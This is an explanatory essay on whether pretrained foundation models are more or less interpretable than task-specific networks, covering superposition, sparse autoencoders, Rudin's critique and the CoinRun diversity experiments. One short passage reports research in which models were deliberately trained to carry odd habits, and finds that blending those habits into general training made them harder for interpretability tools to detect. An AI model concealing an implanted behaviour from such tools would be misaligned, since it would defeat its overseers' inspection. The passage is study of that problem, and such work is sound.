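# Are Pretrained Foundation Models More or Less Interpretable than Task-Specific Networks?

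## What is being compared, and what does it mean for a network to be interpretable?

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed function to that sum and passes on the result, which is called its activation. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs come close to some target. The trained network may work very well even though the people who trained it don't know what its millions of weights do, and interpretability research tries to find this out.

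A task-specific network learns only one job, from data collected for that job. A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can then adapt it to a wide range of tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, where their examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as the common base for many task-specific systems.

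Researchers disagree about which kind of network is easier to interpret. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "interpretable" to mean several different things.

### Two ways to classify a skin lesion

In *NeuroPlast*, Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) built a task-specific network that sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. It is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the image, and it has 13.5 million weights, or parameters. The weights started at random values, and the team trained them on the 10,015 images of HAM10000, a public collection in which every image is labeled with one of the seven diagnoses. Training on human labels like these is called supervised training.

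The clinic could instead use a general image encoder such as DINOv3, a network that turns any picture into a list of numbers. Its pretraining, the general training that comes first, was self-supervised, meaning that the targets came from the images themselves and not from human labels. Similarly, the text model BERT learned by guessing words that its developers had blanked out of ordinary sentences. Encoders of the DINO family learn, among other things, to produce similar outputs for different crops of one photograph. The version of DINOv3 that *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used on skin images converts each picture into a vector of 768 numbers, called the picture's representation.

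The clinic has to add something that turns the representation into a diagnosis. The simplest option is a linear probe. For each diagnosis, the probe multiplies the representation's 768 numbers by 768 weights, adds up the products and adds a constant. It then outputs the diagnosis with the highest total. Seven diagnoses need 7 × 768 + 7 = 5,383 learned numbers, which the clinic fits on its labelled lesions while the encoder stays frozen. Fine-tuning also continues the training of the encoder's own weights on the lesion images.

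The distinction between the two kinds of network is a matter of degree, and fine-tuning blurs it further. Kunwor and colleagues compared DINOv3 with a "cancer baseline", a network specialised in skin cancer. That network is task-specific in purpose, but it was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, before being fine-tuned on about 35,000 lesion images. A plain ImageNet classifier is also hard to place, because it has only one task but that task covers 1,000 categories of things.

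Researchers also use linear probes to check whether some property, such as the presence of hair in the photograph, can be read from a network's inner activations. If a probe fits well, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count overlooking this among the field's recurring traps. In the clinic's system, the probe's weights do affect the output, because the probe produces the diagnosis.

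### Four things a person may want to understand

People want an explanation of a network to be shorter than a full trace of its arithmetic and to use terms they already have. The trace is in one sense a perfect explanation, because it records every step from an input to its output. It is even a formal proof that the network gives that output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it the straightforward explanation. For the lesion classifier, it would be an enormous list of multiplications, and no dermatologist would learn anything from it.

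Calling a network interpretable leaves open what is being explained. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the term "interpretability" covers several different ideas and that any claim about it should specify a definition. It helps to separate four questions here.

A person may want to know what a single feature stands for, such as whether a given activation in the lesion classifier rises with dark pigment, with hair, or with the ruler the photographer laid beside the lesion. Researchers usually answer this by looking at the images that produce the strongest activations.

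Or the person may want to know how the network carries out a computation. An answer here names a circuit, a subset of components and connections that together do an identifiable piece of work, such as comparing the two halves of a lesion for symmetry. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disable it and see whether the output changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that even a clear change supports a modest claim: this intervention had this effect on these inputs. Some other set of components might pass the same test. Lipton's strictest notion, that a person could work through the whole model's calculations in reasonable time, is out of reach for any network of this size. (He notes that large linear models and deep decision trees fail it too.)

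A patient is more likely to ask why the model made a particular prediction. The common tool for this is an attribution map, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Such a map is local, meaning that it explains the output for only one input. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, and Bommasani and colleagues describe how a map that highlights the horizontal stroke in one handwritten 7 tempts people to believe that the model recognises all sevens that way. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and a map may look plausible without being faithful.

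The final question is what the model can do. The lesion classifier assigns one of seven diagnoses, though nobody knows in advance every image on which it will fail. The list of things a foundation model can do has no obvious end. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict the next word, and people then discovered that it could do simple arithmetic and write working fragments of code. Testers can study what a model can do without examining its internals, by designing inputs that require a particular skill.

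Bommasani and colleagues make a similar division into three levels: what a model does, why it does it and how. Their "how" level covers both features and circuits. It is safer to separate these, because a researcher might know what every part responds to without knowing how the parts combine.

A model may do well on one of the four questions and badly on another. For example, a doctor could check by hand how the 768 products in the clinic's linear probe add up to a melanoma score. But Lipton observes that a linear model can be understood part by part only if its inputs can be understood, and the probe's inputs are 768 unnamed features from an opaque encoder. The classifier trained from scratch has a clearly bounded task but may still have units that nobody can describe. "More interpretable" therefore means little unless the question is specified, so the following sections tie each finding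 to one of the four.

### Units, features and superposition

The obvious place to look for meaning is a single unit, which is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel. Sometimes a unit is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one recognisable thing, but often it is polysemantic and responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, not necessarily in a single unit. The network may encode it as a direction in the space of activations, for example one along which unit 3 goes up, unit 40 goes down a little and unit 511 goes up a lot. Joshi and colleagues treat a feature as a purely geometric object and require further evidence to show whether people can understand it, while other researchers include being understandable to people in the definition.

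Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic units. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. A network with more features than that to encode can let their directions overlap. Each unit then takes part in many features, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. The overlap also causes interference, since a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and any two rarely occur together. Researchers have deliberately produced superposition in tiny artificial networks.

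In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, disputed this account. A stock example in the field is a unit in an early vision model that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit also fires for fox faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's view that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

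Whoever is right about the cause, the number of polysemantic units counted in a network depends on how broad a description the counter accepts. For example, "pointed shapes" counts as one meaning, but "cats and cars" counts as two. A comparison must therefore apply the same rule to both networks. Individual units may still be a reasonable place to start. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that one class of neurons in language models gives as sparse a description as the learned features that were supposed to replace them. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice between units, features, circuits and whole populations of units as a hypothesis to test.

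### How a sparse autoencoder works

Those learned features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study, without changing that network. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a simple version whose encoder and decoder share one matrix, M. Each row of M is a direction in activation space, and the rows form the dictionary.

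The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where b is a learned vector of offsets and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of c is the strength of one dictionary direction in x. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Mᵀc, which is just the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength. The dictionary usually has more directions than x has entries: with activations of 512 numbers and a size ratio of 2, it has 1,024.

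Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the strengths multiplied by α, a number the researcher chooses, and it pushes the SAE to rebuild each activation from few directions. Cunningham and colleagues keep every row of M at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer directions, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

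A made-up example with two units and three features shows how the SAE works. Dark pigment has the direction (1, 0), hair (−0.5, 0.87) and a ruler (−0.5, −0.87), spaced at equal angles. The bias b is zero and α is 0.1. An image with pigment at strength 2 gives x = (2, 0). Multiplying by M gives 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns this into c = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). The loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Hair alone at strength 2 gives x = (−1, 1.73) and c = (0, 2, 0), again a perfect reconstruction. The first unit has the value 2 for pigment and −1 for either hair or a ruler, so that unit alone can't distinguish hair from a ruler, but the SAE gives each its own entry in c.

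The method does less well when features occur together. Pigment and hair, both at strength 2, give x = (1, 1.73). The encoder returns c = (1, 1, 0), which identifies the right two features but at half their true strength. The rebuilt vector is (0.5, 0.87), so the squared error is 1 and the loss rises to 1.2. Interference between the features causes this error, which is why the method depends on features being sparse.

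The directions a real SAE learns don't come with names. There are thousands of features, so researchers use a language model to label them. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues followed, the language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description. It then uses that description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the automated interpretability score. A feature described as words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description.

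Both the dictionary and the score have limits. An SAE finds a sparse set of directions that rebuilds the activations well, but Joshi and colleagues stress that other sets may do equally well. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained SAEs disagreed about individual features, although the broader subspaces were stable. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how such disagreements reduced the early enthusiasm for the method in 2024 and 2025. A high score means that a description predicts when a feature is active, but it doesn't show how the feature affects the output. Joshi and colleagues also note that scores can be high even on random structure.

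### What else differs between the two networks

If a study found that people can name more features in DINOv3 than in the lesion classifier, that would not show that broad training made the difference, because the two networks also differ in nearly every other way.

| | Lesion classifier trained from scratch | General encoder with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 13.5 million parameters | About 86 million, plus 5,383 in the probe |
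| Architecture | Convolutional network | Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another |
| Amount of data | 10,015 images | About 1.7 billion images |
| Breadth of data | Skin lesions | Natural images of many kinds |
| Training objective | Name the diagnosis | Self-supervised targets |
| Human labels | Seven diagnoses, from the start | None until the clinic fits the probe |

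Kunwor and colleagues concede that their cancer network and the foundation models differed in architecture, pretraining objective and scale, any of which might explain the result. Matching the architecture helps, but other differences can remain. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* compares frozen encoders on a veterinary task, and the best and worst of them have the same architecture, patch size and input resolution. Their training data and training objectives both differ, so the study attributes the result to the whole pretraining recipe rather than to the objective alone.

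A fair test of pretraining would train one architecture at one size on the same lesions twice, starting once from random weights and once from pretrained ones. It would then measure both networks using the same images, layer and probe settings, and an SAE with the same dictionary size and penalty. Kunwor and colleagues standardized much of the measurement. They used one split of the patients, one image resolution and one probe recipe that was not tuned for individual models, though the lengths of the representations still differed by a factor of four.

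The networks being compared should also have similar accuracy, which researchers easily forget. A network that has learned less may be simpler to explain for that reason alone. In the experiments of Vaussenat and colleagues, the network trained from scratch classified about 78% of the skin images correctly, compared with 87% for a pretrained network of a standard design. Distillation can narrow such a gap by training the new network to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Vaussenat and colleagues tried this, but their stronger network was itself pretrained, so the new network was not a clean case of training from scratch.

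Experiments may never completely separate the effects of some of the differences listed in the table. Separating the breadth of data from its amount would require pretraining one network on a narrow collection and another on a broad collection of the same size, but a narrow collection, such as photographs of skin lesions, doesn't contain a billion images. Experimenters can shrink the broad collection instead, but the resulting network may no longer resemble a foundation model.

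A researcher who wants to know whether broad training itself makes features more readable needs to control for differences such as size, architecture and data. A clinic choosing between two finished systems can do without most of these controls, because it gets those properties together and only needs to know which system its doctors can understand.

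## Why might a foundation model be harder to explain than a network trained for one task?

People who want to explain the clinic's lesion classifier already know that it takes a photograph and names one of seven diagnoses. With a foundation model, they first have to find out which behaviour needs explaining. In the interpretability chapter of the report by Bommasani and colleagues, John Hewitt, Armin Thomas and three co-authors based an argument on this difference. Other researchers have argued from the number of features a network must store, the demands of high-stakes decisions, and the gap between predicting something and understanding it. Some of these arguments apply just as well to task-specific networks.

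### A job with no fixed list of tasks

Hewitt, Thomas and their co-authors concede that task-specific networks are hard to explain too. Two inputs that look the same to a person can produce different outputs, and a network may work well for one group of people and badly for another. A foundation model has these problems on every task it can do, and nobody knows what all those tasks are. Researchers discover more of them by testing for one ability at a time, so they can only find abilities that somebody thought to look for. Psycholinguists, for example, give a language model a sentence with and without a grammatical mistake, and check whether it consistently assigns a higher probability to the correct version.

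People can also ask for the same task in many ways. To have GPT-3 judge whether a film review is positive, a user might follow the review with "Her sentiment towards the film was" or with "My overall feeling was that the movie was". The model's accuracy differs between the two prompts.

A foundation model's accuracy can depend even on the punctuation in its prompt. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 symbols as the separator between the worked examples in a prompt and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from history to mathematics, the gap between the best and worst symbols was 18 percentage points for one small open model and 29 for another. The gap didn't shrink with model size. On a test of common sense, it was 29 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 40 points for one with 70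 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79% on MMLU with "@" as the separator and 33% with "?".

Some of this sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes most of the reported sensitivity to fixed scoring rules, and finds much less variation when another language model judges the answers. Su and colleagues used a deliberately plain test procedure, so scoring could explain part of the gaps they found. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because they also found that, inside the models, good separators directed more attention to the words the model needed from the examples.

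Prompt sensitivity matters when judging what a language model can do, and it arises because users can ask the model for anything in free text. The clinic's image encoder doesn't accept free-text prompts. Once the clinic has frozen the encoder and attached a probe with seven outputs, the system can do exactly as many things as the classifier trained from scratch. The open-ended list of capabilities is therefore a problem for anyone who has to vouch for GPT-3 in general, but much less of a problem for the clinic.

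### One model or many

Hewitt, Thomas and their co-authors think it unlikely that the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with those it uses to translate English into French. If so, working out how it adds two numbers would teach a researcher little about how it translates. Their chapter places foundation models on a spectrum that it calls "one model–many models". At one end, a limited set of general mechanisms serves all the tasks. At the other, the network is in effect a large collection of independent experts that share one set of weights.

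Where a model falls on this spectrum affects all three of the chapter's levels of understanding: what the model does, why it does it and how. At the "what" level, testers who have measured a model on one task may know little about how it performs on the next. At the "why" level, generalizing from one input is even riskier when the conclusion also has to hold for a different task. The chapter also cautions about letting a model explain itself, since language models produce fluent and plausible text whether or not it is true. At the "how" level, there may be a vast number of mechanisms, and existing methods often capture only a small fraction of them.

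Foundation models may be tractable to study if their mechanisms are shared across tasks, but if the mechanisms are independent, every new adaptation needs its own analysis. The chapter's example is a word problem, in which the numbers come with units and the question is in ordinary language. A researcher who has found the model's addition mechanism can check whether it is also active when the model solves word problems. If it is, part of the new explanation is already done, and the researcher has better grounds for believing that the mechanism performs addition and not something narrower. If it isn't, that belief becomes doubtful, and the work on word problems has to start from scratch.

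The argument also tends to rest on an unequal comparison. A lesion classifier is surely easier to explain than a model that translates, programs and does arithmetic, but it does only one job. A hospital that uses task-specific networks for ten tasks has ten networks to explain. If each task needs three mechanisms, those networks contain thirty in total. A foundation model at the "many models" end contains thirty as well, and researchers must also tell them apart inside one set of weights. If a foundation model instead performs all ten tasks with eight shared mechanisms, researchers need to understand only those eight and the ways they combine.

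A network trained for a single task can also use more than one mechanism. The lesion classifier might recognise melanoma one way in photographs that include a ruler and another way in the rest, and an explanation of the first mechanism would then mislead people about the second. More varied work pushes a network towards the "many models" end, so a network trained from scratch on ten labelled tasks at once could end up there without any pretraining. Size matters indirectly, because a large network has room for more separate mechanisms.

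### More features than dimensions

A broad job may also make individual features harder to read. The reasoning comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who built the tiny networks in which researchers first produced superposition on purpose. They invented the data. Each input x is a list of n features, most of which are zero at any one time. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then rebuild it:

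h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction the network assigns to one feature, and b and ReLU have the same function as in a sparse autoencoder. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network could set W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature and drops the second. Or it could set W = [1, −1], which stores both in opposite directions along the same line. Suppose that each feature is simply on or off, that each is on for 5% of inputs independently of the other, and that b is zero. W = [1, −1] then gives:

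| Features present | Share of inputs | h | What the network rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | Neither |
| First only | 4.75% | 1 | First only |
| Second only | 4.75% | −1 | Second only |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | Neither |

Both features are on in one input in 400, where they cancel and the network loses both. It reconstructs all other inputs perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each feature is on with probability p, sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of 2p², while dropping one feature gives p. When p is 5%, sharing gives an error of 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 from dropping a feature. Sharing is better for any p below one half.

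The ReLU makes this possible. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues write the loss roughly as

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. With two equally important features in one dimension, dropping one gives a loss of 1 and storing both gives 2, so a purely linear network never gains by overlapping. With a ReLU, negative interference costs nothing as long as only one feature is present, because the ReLU cuts it off at zero.

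Someone studying h finds one unit that rises for one feature and falls for another, and a linear probe cannot fully separate the two. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear reading of h recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU recovers about 95% of it in the 5% case. A researcher using a linear probe could therefore wrongly conclude that the network barely stores a feature it stores well.

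### Why a broad world invites overlap

In the toy model, broader training data increase the number of features worth storing and make each feature rarer. A general image encoder can use beaks, brickwork and sheet music as well as pigment. If dark pigment appears in half of all lesion photographs, a network trained only on those photographs gains no advantage from sharing a dimension between features over dropping one. If the lesion photographs are instead one in a thousand pictures in a broad collection, pigment appears in one picture in 2,000. Sharing a dimension with an equally rare, unrelated feature then adds a thousandth as much error as dropping one would.

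Elhage and colleagues found that networks stored more features when each feature appeared less often. They trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

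The importance weights also make the training objective relevant. A classifier that only needs to distinguish seven diagnoses can discard any feature that doesn't help. Self-supervised training favors keeping many more features, because developers don't know which ones later users will need. If the lesion classifier has cleaner units, that may be because it discards most of the information in the image.

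But the extra overlap may cause little interference on the clinic's images. Some features occur together, as pigment and hair do in photographs of skin. The toy networks tended to give such features directions at right angles to one another, and to give opposite directions to features that never occur together. One network stored two groups of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Directions within each group were nearly at right angles, so the overlap was between the groups. If a large encoder did the same, skin features would overlap mainly with features of things that don't appear in lesion photographs, such as buildings or steam trains. A dermatologist who looked only at lesions would then see little interference, but a researcher who searched the whole pretraining collection for the images that most activate one unit would find both skin and steam trains and call the unit polysemantic.

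### What extra width does

Bigger models also have more dimensions, but in the toy model this relieves the shortage of capacity less than one might expect. Elhage and colleagues found that when features far outnumber dimensions and are all alike, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns, so each feature gets no more room than before. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, in which features overlap and the network still leaves some out, from full representation, in which every feature has a direction. During the partial phase, a wider network can use its new dimensions to represent features it previously left out.

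The evidence from large language models is more encouraging. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or a piece of one) as a feature and measured the overlap between the tokens' directions in the final layer, where more than fifty thousand tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. All four families showed strong superposition, but the average squared overlap between two directions fell roughly in proportion to 1/m as the width m grew.

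Only the features present in an input can interfere with the reading of another feature. As a rough calculation, suppose 20 other features are present at equal strength, and each contributes an average squared overlap of 1/m, where m is the network's width. The expected squared error is then 20/m, so the typical error is about 0.16 of a feature's strength at a width of 768 and about 0.08 at 3,072. Because the total number of features doesn't enter this calculation, a model could store a million features and still allow a fairly clean reading of each, provided that few are active at once and their directions are spread out evenly.

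Shi and colleagues caution that the measurements cover tokens in one layer and don't show what happens in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues also had no task-specific networks for comparison, since all four model families learned from broad text. Their result therefore describes the effect of size among foundation models but doesn't establish the effect of breadth.

The capacity argument is about whether a person can tell what a feature stands for by looking at one unit. It doesn't rule out other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed for networks whose units respond to several features. Such polysemantic units are also not good evidence that a network has too few dimensions for its features. Shi and colleagues describe networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own, in which several features still end up on the same unit because the random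 starting weights happened to favour it. Rotating two orthogonal feature directions 45 degrees away from the units' axes also makes both units respond to both features, even though the directions still don't overlap. A small lesion classifier could have mixed units for either reason.

Elhage and colleagues report from experience that units with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models, while many units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly have one. This fits the argument, but the difference could also come from the type of data, text or images, or from the architectures. They also say it is very unclear how far their results from toy models carry over to real networks.

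### Rudin's plea for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to a much larger class of models. She asks people who make decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment to replace opaque models that are explained afterwards with models whose form is restricted so that a person can follow them.

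Rudin argues that an added explanation can't be completely faithful to the model it explains. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If it matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matches the model's output 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the user can't tell which one. Even when the outputs match closely, the two models may use different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. She makes a similar complaint about attribution maps. For one photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same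 as the map for "transverse flute".

Rudin's one-sentence alternative to COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. There is a separate dispute about how often interpretable models do so in problems such as image recognition.

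Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the wide use of foundation models conflicts with Rudin's plea. The lesion classifier also conflicts with it, because a network with no restriction on its form is just as much a black box by her standard. Replacing the foundation model with the classifier would therefore not satisfy her. Her objection concerns the reasons for particular predictions, and it applies to deep networks in general, whatever data they learned from.

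Rudin holds that the right restriction for making a model interpretable depends on the field. In one field, the predicted risk may only be allowed to rise with a certain measurement, while in another the model may be limited to very few inputs. The developers of a foundation model can't choose such a restriction because they don't know what people will use the model for. A clinic that uses the model can still add one at the end, roughly as in Rudin's example from computer vision. Her colleagues attached a final layer that compares parts of a bird photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. That sum produces the answer, so it faithfully explains the last step, but the layers underneath determine what counts as similar and remain as opaque as before. The clinic would face the same limit whether it added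 the layer to a pretrained encoder or to a network trained from scratch.

Rudin also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret. She puts COMPAS in this category because its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Many foundation models belong to companies that keep the weights private, and Bommasani and colleagues ask whether interpretability research will make models understandable to everyone or only to researchers and owners. They warn that companies could exaggerate small advances in interpretability to justify continued use of their models. Secrecy may be the biggest practical obstacle for a hospital or a court, but a company could remove it by publishing the model, without changing the network.

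### Predicting the brain without understanding it

Some scientists want to understand a network because they use it as a model of something else, such as the brain or human behavior. Serre and Pavlick (2025) discuss two such foundation models in *From Prediction to Understanding*. One learned from recordings of mouse visual cortex and predicts how neurons in other mice will respond, including to new kinds of images. The other, Centaur, learned from hundreds of psychology experiments and predicts people's next choices better than classical cognitive models do.

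Serre and Pavlick doubt that such accuracy amounts to an explanation. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the motion of the planets well, although it was false. They also cite models that predicted simulated orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that the models had not learned the Newtonian laws that generated all their data. Critics of Centaur found that it sometimes predicts choices accurately without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices, which is not how people decide. Serre and Pavlick worry that neuroscientists will replace one black box with another of comparable complexity. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) likewise criticizes Centaur for having neither a mechanism nor a theory.

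Of the four questions, this one is closest to asking how a network carries out a computation, but answering it takes more. Interpretability researchers could trace every circuit in Centaur, and psychologists might still learn nothing about people if people's minds work differently. This problem probably doesn't come from pretraining or breadth. The orbit models were trained on a narrow kind of data that follows a simple law, and they still didn't learn the law. A network trained on a single psychology experiment could also work differently from people's minds. The classical models that Centaur outperformed are easier to understand than either kind of trained network because psychologists wrote them as theories. Broad success mainly makes it easier to mistake accurate prediction for an explanation, as when a model predicts the results of hundreds of experiments.

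Serre and Pavlick see some hope of explaining foundation models. They point out that researchers have found simple components in language models that combine into longer circuits for doing arithmetic or recalling facts. Researchers can also add one direction to a model's activations to make "good" lead to "bad", or another to make it lead to the Spanish "bueno", and these directions work across contexts. If somebody found a mechanism in Centaur that played the same role in many different experiments, psychologists would have a general hypothesis to test on people. They could not have inferred that generality from a network trained on one experiment.

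## Why might broad training produce features that people can read more easily?

Broad training may produce more readable features because a network trained on many situations does better with properties that recur across them, and people usually have words for those properties. A network trained on only a few situations can rely on any pattern that happens to fit them, such as the exact colour of a few pixels. According to the capacity argument, however, broad training makes units harder to read because it gives the network more features to pack into them.

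### The diversity hypothesis

Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI stated this idea precisely in 2020 as the diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. In a picture, edges and colours are at a low level, objects are higher, and the ways objects combine are higher still.

The argument for the "only if" half is that a feature has to be fairly general before a person can recognise it, and without varied data, training doesn't favour general features over memorised ones, which perform just as well in training. Hilton's team expected the "if" half to hold very often, but not always, because a network can ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task.

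Their evidence came from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, lava and spinning saws to reach a coin. The team trained a small convolutional network to play, taking in one frame at a time and producing the next move and an estimate of its chance of success. In the third of its five convolutional layers, the team found directions that responded to recognisable things, such as coins, saws and enemies moving left. They had much less success in the other layers. CoinRun randomly generates the layout of each level, but it has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. Below the level of objects, the features seemed to be mostly memorised colour combinations, and above it they were mixtures that were hard to decipher.

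The team varied diversity by training the same network architecture on between 100 and 100,000 levels, twice for each number of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features from each network without seeing how many levels it was trained on. They considered whether each feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the success estimate made sense. For each number of levels, the table shows the average of their four ratings and the average success rate of the two networks.

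| Training levels | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4%, 53% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 6%, 23% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 10%, 21% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24%, 45% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54%, 90% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 75%, 90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70%, 96% | 99% |

All fourteen networks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the levels they had trained on, so their training scores did not show the difference. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

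Every rating at 10,000 levels or more was higher than every rating at 3,000 or fewer. That is a large effect for a measure so noisy that the two raters gave 53% and 9% to the same network trained on 100 levels. But readability didn't always rise with generalisation. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 points while the average rating, if anything, fell.

Hilton's team acknowledged that a rater could guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the graphs, which could bias the ratings in favour of the hypothesis. They also acknowledged that they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They called the hypothesis highly unproven.

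The experiment also doesn't test foundation models directly, because all fourteen networks were task-specific. It varied the diversity of the data within one task, not the number of tasks. Foundation models learn from diverse data by definition, but task-specific networks can too. The hypothesis also applies separately at each level of abstraction. The clinic's general encoder was trained on a huge variety of objects, but its training data may not have varied much in the fine structure of lesions, where a classifier trained only on lesion photographs might have the advantage.

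### Later tests

Later work with CoinRun shows that a readable feature may not stay readable when the game changes. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. Another group put it in random places and found that the trained player generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. When they searched for features again in the altered game, they found no clean coin feature, only several that mixed coins with saws or coloured ground. The altered game also looked slightly different, which may account for some of the change. The diversity hypothesis can explain the rest, because the coin's position never varied in training. But in that case, "coin detector" was an accurate label only for levels like those used in training.

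Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun. The networks had low error on test data, but interpretability tools indicated that the networks didn't adequately represent the relevant features, and they badly mispredicted the reward in unfamiliar scenes. Training on randomly generated levels was evidently not enough to make the networks represent those features, perhaps because a shortcut predicts this reward well enough.

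Language models provide a less favourable hint. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines models that researchers trained to have an odd habit, to see whether interpretability tools can detect it. Even among models with equally strong habits, the way researchers had produced the training data substantially affected how easily the tools detected them. Blending the relevant examples into a model's general training, instead of adding them afterwards, also seemed to make habits harder to detect, with one exception. So a broad mixture of data may hide a narrow behaviour. However, finding one behaviour is different from naming a model's features, and the features could be easier to name even when a particular behaviour is harder to find.

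### The argument from convergence

If networks with different designs and training data develop similar representations as they improve, then something outside the networks, presumably the structure of the world, is shaping those representations. People's concepts also reflect that structure, so a good broad model's features ought to be closer to human concepts than a narrow model's.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that different models' representations are converging, and takes its name from Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. To compare two models, the paper takes each image in a collection and finds the k images with the most similar representations in each model. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the images. If k is 10 and the lists share three images on average, the score is 0.3.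 With 1,000 images and the same k, unrelated models would score only about 0.01 by chance. The measure also works between a vision model and a language model, if one gets the pictures and the other gets their captions.

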